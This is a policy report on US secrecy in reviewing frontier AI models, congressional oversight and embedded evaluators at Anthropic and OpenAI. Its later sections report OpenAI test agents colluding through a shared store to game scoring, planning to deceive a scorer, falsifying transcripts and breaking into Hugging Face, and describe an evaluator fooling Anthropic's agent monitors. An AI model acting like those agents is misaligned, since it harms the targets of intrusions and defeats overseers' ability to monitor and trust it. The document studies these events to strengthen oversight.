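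More money would help, but the change also gives Cairncross a lot of power. If the anonymous accounts are correct, he helped stop the centre's reports, his office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and the centre's leaders now answer partly to him. Under the order, the NSA must also consult him about which models are covered. A CAISSI scientist who disagreed with one of those decisions would be criticising a superior and would have no public report in which to do so.

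### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The new system contains both classified and unclassified information. Officials can legally share classified information only with people who have clearance and a need to know, and disclosing it to anyone else can be a crime. Unclassified information has no such restriction, although an agency may still have legal grounds for refusing a request to see it.

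| | Status | Who can see it | What everyone else can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and thresholds | Classified | The NSA and other agencies involved; the order lets them share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | That the tests measure cyber ability |
| Review framework | Unclassified but unpublished | The agencies that wrote it and the companies they briefed | The outline in the executive order |
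| Test results | Partly classified, if they come from the NSA's benchmarks; CAISI's own reports unpublished since June | Agencies and, usually, the model's developer | Whatever the developer chooses to report |
| Trusted partners | Unpublished | The agencies and developers that choose them | Names that a developer releases, such as Anthropic's eleven in April |

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarks and thresholds. The administration chose not to publish the framework and to stop CAISI's reports, although the centre's earlier evaluations show that the centre could write about cyber ability without revealing classified material. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, but not for the classified thresholds.

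### The security case for secrecy

A test of hacking ability is a set of attack exercises. The NSA's best exercises presumably draw on what it knows about the real systems it defends and those it spies on. Publishing them could reveal weaknesses in American networks and the limits of the agency's knowledge. Even the passing score is sensitive, because a developer could avoid review by training a model to score just below it.

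The names of trusted partners could also help an enemy. Each partner has a powerful model with some of its safeguards removed, and a foreign spy agency might find a small utility easier to break into than Anthropic. If a test report showed that one model was much better than the rest at breaking into banks, criminals would know which one to steal. Attackers could also use GOLD EAGLE's list of unrepaired flaws to break into the affected systems.

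The government can also change an unpublished framework quickly when a new model does something unexpected. Federal agencies often take months to consult the public on a rule, while developers now release major models every few weeks. Defenders may have only a short head start before attackers get similar abilities, and the first Glasswing partners used theirs to find 10,000 serious flaws. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because a model is also an ordinary commercial product, but people don't expect a government to publish everything it learns from testing a weapon.

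### Checking for error and favour

The June directive shows why outsiders might still want to see the rules. Anthropic argued that it had lost its best model over a jailbreak that unlocked no unusual capabilities, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these arguments, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. Without a published standard or the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the directive was a necessary precaution or a damaging mistake.

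Favouritism is just as hard to rule out. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. The government then gave Anthropic an order, but it made only a request to OpenAI, which had time to negotiate. The reason may be innocent, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. The government also restricted OpenAI, which is some evidence that it was responding to powerful models rather than punishing one company. A published rule would let people test that explanation against the next case.

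The choice of trusted partners also has commercial consequences. A security firm with early access can find and repair flaws that its competitors cannot, and Ropes & Gray warned that the arrangement could create tiers of companies. According to Protect Democracy, independent programmers who maintain widely used free software have no apparent way to apply to the government to become trusted partners. The people who maintain some of the software that most needs checking may therefore be unable to get the best tool for checking it.

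The administration could fix most of this without releasing classified material. It could publish who decides, how long a review may last, what qualifies an organisation as a partner and how a developer can appeal. None of these details would help an attacker. It could keep partners' names private but report how many there are in each industry and how many applicants it rejected. It could also let CAISI publish overall scores again.

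Even the secret threshold could be partly checked. The NSA could publish a cryptographic hash of its rules, as Anthropic did with its unrepaired flaws, adding random text before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. A judge or inspector with clearance could later confirm that the agency had applied the same threshold to every company. This would reveal if the agency had quietly changed a rule to suit one developer, but it would not show that the threshold was sensible.

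## Lawmakers and civil society without the documents, June to November 2026

Congress is supposed to oversee the agencies that had begun reviewing new AI models and the companies that make them. In the summer of 2026, its members got much of their information about both from newspapers and company blogs. Several wrote letters asking for more, but these had no legal force, so recipients could answer fully, vaguely or not at all.

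### Questions for the administration

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 about the order that stopped CAISI from publishing its test results. The letter, on the website of the Office of Senator Budd (2026), cites the Wall Street Journal as its source for the order. Nothing in it indicates that anyone had told him why CAISI had to stop or for how long. Budd asked the two officials to let CAISI keep working and to publish its research where possible, because outside researchers build on it and businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not mention a bill, but Congress decides CAISI's funding and could pass a law requiring it to publish. Knowing whether the halt was temporary would help Congress make either decision.

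Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials on August 3. They wanted Congress to pass a law on reviewing frontier models, and their nine questions covered what such a law would have to settle. According to the text from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked:

- what standards the administration used to decide that a model was too dangerous to release, and under what legal authority
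- which agencies and officials made the decision, and whether outside experts could help design the tests
- how a company could present evidence or appeal
- how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous ability
- whether officials kept proper records of changes they had informally told developers to make.

The senators did not request any model's test results in their nine questions. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

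The letter also shows how little independent evidence the senators had. It attributes the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to an undisclosed concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", which is close to Anthropic's own account. The administration had not published a fuller account, so if officials had stronger evidence, the senators were criticising them on the basis of the company's version.

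The senators' deadline passed in early September. A week later, advocacy groups were still asking the president to release the review framework, so any reply the senators received had not made it public.

### Questions about unreleased models

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Bessent on August 5 about models that only a developer's staff can use. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the previous month, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems. Both cases involved unreleased models. Banks pointed out that testing before sale is enough to protect the public from most products, but an AI model can do damage before anyone sells it.

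*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), published by his office, reproduces his questions. He asked which facts about these models matter most for national security, how hard it would be for China to steal them, and when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially. He needed the answers for decisions on whether to set up an oversight body such as a "FINRA for AI", named after the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and what Bessent should raise in coming talks with China. Banks suggested that if a policy is worth adopting alone, the United States loses nothing by asking China to match it, even if China cheats. He asked for staff to be briefed within 60 days.

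Developers must send California summaries on internal deployment. These may already have contained part of the answer, but a US senator has no clear way to obtain them.

On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and a group of 22 wrote to Anthropic. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls. They had read in the press that monitoring systems were sometimes disconnected during earlier tests. They asked Anthropic what safety measures it had adopted since its incidents.

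They also called for hearings, where members can press a witness who gives an incomplete answer. As the minority party, House Democrats could not issue subpoenas on their own. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described their plan for a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the House. They won it in November and take control in January 2027. In the meantime, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was in a stronger position. He sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by October 1, for an investigation that a Senate subcommittee planned to open.

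### Renewing the law behind GOLD EAGLE

While these members waited for answers, Congress had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind GOLD EAGLE. The law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share information with each other or with the government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It was written to last ten years. It expired in September 2025, was restored after about six weeks, lapsed again, and was then due to expire on September 30, 2026.

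A senior official warned that GOLD EAGLE would struggle without the law. To judge that warning, a member of Congress would want to know which companies take part, what they hand over, who else receives it and what they can no longer be sued for. The White House had published none of this. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the group's lawsuit over the records, says journalists had also raised questions about the Treasury's oversight of the clearinghouse and the funding of its central technology system.

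The House put a ten-year renewal of the law into its annual defence bill in July, but the Senate's version did not include one. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, would not accept a long renewal unless Congress also adopted his amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. On August 8 the Senate instead passed a temporary funding bill that extended the law to December 11. An earlier House funding bill had left the extension out. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the House passed the Senate's bill on September 1 by 370 to 48.

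Congress therefore extended the protections by about ten weeks. Some members may have had private briefings on GOLD EAGLE, but the public knew very little. On August 7, Protect Democracy had asked four agencies for the programme's terms, and it had received no pages by the day of the House vote.

Seeing the terms would probably not have changed that vote. Members were voting to keep the government open, and the 2015 law covers far more than GOLD EAGLE. An argument about social media blocked a longer renewal. The case is therefore weaker evidence of harm than Protect Democracy suggested when it told the court it needed the records before September 30.

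The terms matter more in deciding what a long-term renewal should contain. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He told Roll Call that the law's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Lawmakers could more easily fill such gaps if they knew what AI companies share through GOLD EAGLE and what they hold back for fear of being sued.

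They also had little way to test the official's warning. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in information sharing under the short extensions, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. GOLD EAGLE is new, so the official could still be right. Congress kept the protections in place for the programme, but a week after the House vote, Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reported that the White House was narrowing it.

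On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law into the final defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share warnings faster. Bureaucracy Times, a commentary site, reported in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) that on November 23 the law was still due to expire on December 11.

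### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy sent its requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports. It asked for the text or terms of both GOLD EAGLE and the review framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for each, and it asked the agencies to respond quickly.

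The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office asked the group to deliver its request another way. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not acknowledged the requests after ten days.

Such delays are common and may have nothing to do with AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release two newer versions of a model while someone waited 171 days for the rules on reviewing the first.

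Protect Democracy sued on September 1, the day of the House vote. It asked a federal court in Washington to make the agencies finish their searches by September 15 and release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. The group argued that after that, the records would come too late for the people who needed them, including Congress, businesses making investments, and California legislators voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a supporting declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator. Courts had accepted similar arguments before, including that records about the census were needed before it closed and that records about an impeachment were needed before the trial ended.

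The government responded quickly to the lawsuit, producing 132 almost entirely redacted pages by September 15. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the pages showed little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Also on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month. On October 30 the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of those records.

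| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber law, confidential advice within government |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying approved trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 cyber law, confidential business information |

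The government cited the 2015 law, which Congress had extended two months earlier, as a reason to keep the framework secret. The law is meant to protect cyber-threat information that companies share. Applying it to rules that officials wrote themselves seems to go beyond that purpose, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by November 6.

The national security claim is also odd, because that exemption covers only properly classified records, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps someone classified it later, or the official spoke imprecisely.

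The refusal still revealed a few facts. The government said it withheld the names of trusted partners because they came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence to the cyber director's office. The first message approving partners is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework's date. Officials were therefore deciding who could use new models before they had finished the rules for doing so.

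The list includes no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Another agency may hold them, or officials may never have given companies written terms. If they never did, members of Congress could not have read the terms before voting, even with full access.

### Whether secrecy favours the largest companies

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations sent President Trump a letter on September 9. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some passages might have to stay secret but wanted the framework's standards, requirements and structure published. They argued that Congress needed the full framework to write its own rules for frontier AI. They also warned that showing it only to the largest companies could shape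 the market in those companies' favour and make regulatory capture easier.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that Meta and Nvidia joined them at a White House meeting on August 4, and that smaller developers were unhappy at being left out. A start-up whose next model might qualify for review could not know how to secure it, how long to delay its release or how to get its customers approved as trusted partners, while a large competitor could plan for all of this and had been able to object to parts of the draft.

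The effect may not be large. Few small companies have a model near the frontier, and the review mainly burdens the biggest developers. Sources told Axios that the framework leaves out open models, which could help smaller labs that publish theirs, but The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering adding them. The letter does not name any company that lost business.

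The coalition's strongest argument is that three developers helped to write the rules by commenting on the draft, a chance their smaller competitors did not get. Publishing the framework would end most of this advantage without exposing the classified tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly told The Daily Signal that there might be reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works.

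### Closed and classified briefings

Officials who do not want to publish something can brief members of Congress in private. Members can generally repeat what they learn at a briefing that is closed to the public but not classified, while classified briefings have much stricter rules. LaCasse reported that in September Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a closed, unclassified briefing for members of both parties. The speakers were to include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

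Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, because their office gives them access to classified information. The executive branch still has much control over which members see what. Congressional aides do need clearances, and few people in a typical office have one. Officials can also restrict a sensitive briefing to members alone. This is a serious limit, because aides draft the bills, prepare the questions and often know the subject better than the members do.

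In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A briefing on an AI model's hacking ability would put most senators in the same position.

Members also cannot discuss classified facts in public afterwards. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would anger Americans, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. They found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a Senate or House debate, but their own chamber can punish them. A senator who learned in a classified briefing that a model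 had passed the government's secret threshold could consider that when voting, but she could not ask an uncleared expert whether the threshold made sense or tell voters the real reason for her vote.

These rules also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much Congress knows. Warner, one of the five senators who wrote in August, now holds Rockefeller's old post, which gives him some of the best access to secrets in Congress (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He may have known more than the letter shows, but he could not have put classified facts in it. The reply the senators asked for would have dealt with much of this problem, since everyone could have discussed the rules in the unclassified part and only the sensitive details would have gone in the annex.

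There is little good evidence on how well Congress is advised about AI. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, now does some of that work. According to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO told Congress in November that experts wanted the 2015 cyber law renewed for the long term, but it did not mention that the law had lapsed twice and was about to expire again.

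The GAO employs staff with security clearances and has a legal right to most agency records. Congress could ask it to read the framework and any terms for GOLD EAGLE, then report publicly on whether officials follow them. None of the three Senate letters to the administration included a request for such an independent review.

### Setting duties without seeing test results

Lawmakers do not always need a company's risk information to regulate it. Three states passed reporting laws without first obtaining the developers' internal files. LaCasse reported that California had enacted two more laws by mid-September. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Lawmakers can even pass a law because they don't know what a company knows, since they can require the company to tell a regulator.

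This argument works well for the problem Banks raised. Congress could require developers to report on their unreleased models without knowing anything about any particular model. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already negotiating an AI safety bill in September, reportedly prompted mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning.

But lawmakers who know little about past failures can easily write the wrong duty into law. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, does not clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators who had seen reports of earlier near misses might have included any escape from a test environment in the definition.

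Faegre Drinker reported that the break-ins had also led to a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Banks's letter, OpenAI did not realise that its agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. If that is right, OpenAI would not have known to use a kill switch during those days, and a duty to monitor agents would have been at least as useful as a duty to be able to stop them. The House Democrats' questions about monitoring could have helped Congress decide between the two.

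The argument is weakest when Congress is overseeing the government. Budd wanted CAISI's results published, but the five senators and Protect Democracy mainly asked for rules, names and legal reasons. A new duty on AI companies would not show Congress why the Commerce Department shut down a model, or under what authority the cyber director's office approves a developer's customers.

The administration wants a simple extension of the 2015 law, so Congress could press for those answers by making publication of GOLD EAGLE's terms a condition of the next extension. One committee chairman, Paul, has already held up a long renewal for more than a year over a demand unrelated to AI.

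## Independent evaluators inside AI companies, 2026

When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on August 10 to ask how it monitored its agents, three outside researchers had already spent four days in the company's offices studying what those agents had done. This was an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee who assesses risks. Congress had no comparable access, but OpenAI had invited the researchers and could remove almost any unpublished information from their report.

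### What testers miss from outside

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface, usually shortly before release. They can measure what the model can do, but they cannot see how the developer uses it, what the developer's in-house agents have permission to access, or whether anyone reads the alerts when an agent misbehaves.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument, but the facts support it, since the main model in the break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

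Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe a published figure that only an insider could have put in context. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its in-house agents' activity. Yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in. The figure may have been correct, but the unmonitored share included some of the riskiest work in the company.

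Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, and attackers can steal them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its keys earlier in the year, though the key only gave access to public models. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company office has fewer credentials that attackers could steal.

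Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant. Those inspectors have legal authority to be there, whereas an AI developer can ask its evaluators to leave.

### One evaluator at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions.

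Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. The public at first got three paragraphs, in which METR (2026) reported that Rein had found several new weaknesses, that Anthropic had fixed some, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In May, METR published fuller findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies.

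Rein concluded that Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks. The chance of catching any single attack was much lower. Some agent activity escaped the monitors, and he could reliably fool them. He suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. Anthropic could not have disclosed the new weaknesses in its own report because it had not known about them.

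Rein also found that the models were bad at exploiting such weaknesses. He collected 16 good ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and 16 bad ones, then asked models to tell them apart. The best model was right 59% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. A human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. The models knew little about how Anthropic's safeguards worked, and Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on this. That makes the reassurance temporary, because a later model might learn about the safeguards from the company's code.

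One person spent three weeks examining part of a system, so the review was incomplete. METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, such as whether a person reviewed it in time. Anthropic also changes its systems often, so some of the findings were probably out of date by May.

### How the agents broke into Hugging Face

The second assessment followed an accident. On July 7 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a code called a flag. Its creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they all fetched software from the same internal store.

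According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed on July 8 that it could leave messages in the store, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them for cheating. Although OpenAI had not set up any such check, hundreds of agents tried to deceive the scorer they expected. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face cut them off on July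 13.

OpenAI already had a warning. Agents had gained administrator control of an earlier copy of the store on June 26, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and within a day the new agents found a way to communicate again.

### Six days at OpenAI

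Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. They planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

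The extra days let the investigators correct a mistake that a two-day review might have repeated. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation, so it is hard to tell what outsiders would have learned without the investigators. The investigators added independent evidence about the agents' motives and quoted the agents' reasoning. They also disclosed limits in their records, estimating that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board and that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts while practising ways to hide what they did. All the falsification they found was on a small scale.

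They could not question the research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for it themselves. The agreement also excluded several subjects:

- message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
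- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

The public therefore received an independent account of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them.

Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, since most were very long. The investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and tended to favor the attackers in their accounts. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

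OpenAI could also redact any unpublished information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The investigators stated that they had noted every other redaction important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The British testing institute has felt the same pressure, which evaluators rarely acknowledge so openly.

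### Seven choices for the next assessment

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. The first two cases fell well short of the paper's recommendations, which is unsurprising because one was a pilot and the other an incident investigation.

| Choice | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
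| Scope | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Monitoring, limits on what agents can do, and model alignment |
| Kinds of access | Systems, information and staff | Records and staff | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees doing similar work |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days | Continuous |
| Timing | One-off, by agreement | After an incident | Ongoing, with targeted investigations after incidents or major changes |
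| Terms | Agreed for this exercise | Agreed for this investigation | Access, security, independence and legal protection settled in advance |
| Publication | Short notice, then detailed findings in May | Detailed report with broad redaction rights | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redaction rights |
| Escalation | No formal route described | Outside the seven questions | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

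The scope should include alignment because some warning signs appear during training and may not be visible in the finished model. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the final version cannot see that increase.

Evaluators with access to documents, systems and staff can check each source against the others. For example, a document might state that staff review every alert within an hour. Evaluators could check the alert system to see whether they do, and an engineer might explain that the team stopped reviewing one category in June because it produced too many false alarms.

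Continuous access is the most demanding recommendation. It lets evaluators check whether a fix still works after the next change to the system. It also costs more, and people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise each other. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Rotation would be difficult now because few people are qualified to do the work.

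Developers have reasonable worries too. An evaluator may overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor, although the developer's own employees can often do the same. A waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the risk. Written findings can also end up in court. For example, a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in creates evidence that a more secretive competitor does not. This is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory.

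Escalation matters most when a company disagrees with a finding. Anthropic took less than a day to repair one of the flaws Rein found, but METR's account does not describe what he could have done if the company had refused. Under the paper's proposal, he could have gone to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company would have had to publish which recommendations it accepted.

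### A redaction clause that keeps the bad news

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed four grounds on which a developer could redact an evaluator's report: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidential information of third parties. A company could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. A contract could put this into practice as follows:

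1. The company has ten working days to request the removal of particular words, and must name one of the four grounds each time.
2. It proposes replacement wording that preserves the finding.
3. It cannot remove what the evaluators tested, what they found, how serious they consider it, what access the company refused, or whether it has fixed the problem.
4. The evaluators decide. If the company still objects, an expert whom both sides chose in advance settles the matter within five days.
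5. The published report marks each removal with its ground and states whether it affects the conclusions. The evaluators restore security details once the company has fixed the weakness.

The clause would work like this on five sentences from an invented report.

| Draft sentence | Company's objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed 14 of 40 staged attacks. | Customers will lose confidence. | Unchanged |
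| All 14 attacks used the same method, which works as follows. | Attackers could copy it. | "All 14 attacks used the same method." |
| The monitor is a small model trained on the following data. | The training data is a trade secret. | "The monitor is a small model." |
| Managers learned of the weakness in March but postponed the repair until after the launch of a named product. | The launch plans are confidential. | The same sentence without the product's name |
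| The company refused to provide the logs for April. | This is irrelevant. | Unchanged |

Under the terms of the August investigation, OpenAI could have removed at least the first four sentences completely.

Commercial sensitivity is the easiest ground to abuse. A company could invoke it for any finding that might hurt its business, such as a monitor that misses 35% of attacks, so the contract should limit this ground to facts that a competitor could use. Legal privilege also needs a limit, because a company could have its lawyers run an internal inquiry and then claim privilege over everything it found. The clause should protect the lawyers' advice but not the underlying facts.

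Companies have previously accepted stricter terms than OpenAI's. In the exercise behind the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also let METR publish without their approval, although METR left out some context and did not mark every omission.

The paper also mentions an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But letting the company use the clause after reading the draft would defeat the purpose of a narrow redaction clause, so any right to withdraw should end before the evaluators share their results.

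### What the chief executives promised

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside review team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

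Anthropic has started to do what Amodei promised. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a recent victim of an AI break-in.

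OpenAI has done less than Altman promised, but it did let one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spend three weeks testing its monitoring of in-house agents. METR published the results on October 22 and reported several new weaknesses. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to hire them. But he argued that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz thought was plausible, but it did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. That looks less likely now that Apollo has complained,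 in December, that OpenAI narrowed its pilot.

### From embedded access to an audit

Evaluators need a standard for what counts as good enough, as well as access. Brundage and colleagues addressed this in January 2026, before either embedded assessment, when they proposed frontier AI auditing. An auditor would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

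The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, including its decision-making and computing hardware, because a model that looks safe can still be dangerous if the company is badly run.

The four levels of assurance indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best outside assessments of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and judges the company as a whole. At levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible, auditors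 would take progressively less on trust.

Deep access alone does not justify a high level. Rein saw far more of Anthropic's monitoring than an outside tester could, but he studied too little of the company to support a level 2 judgement about it. In the OpenAI investigation, the evaluators depended on the company to collect the data, and a dishonest company could have exploited that dependence.

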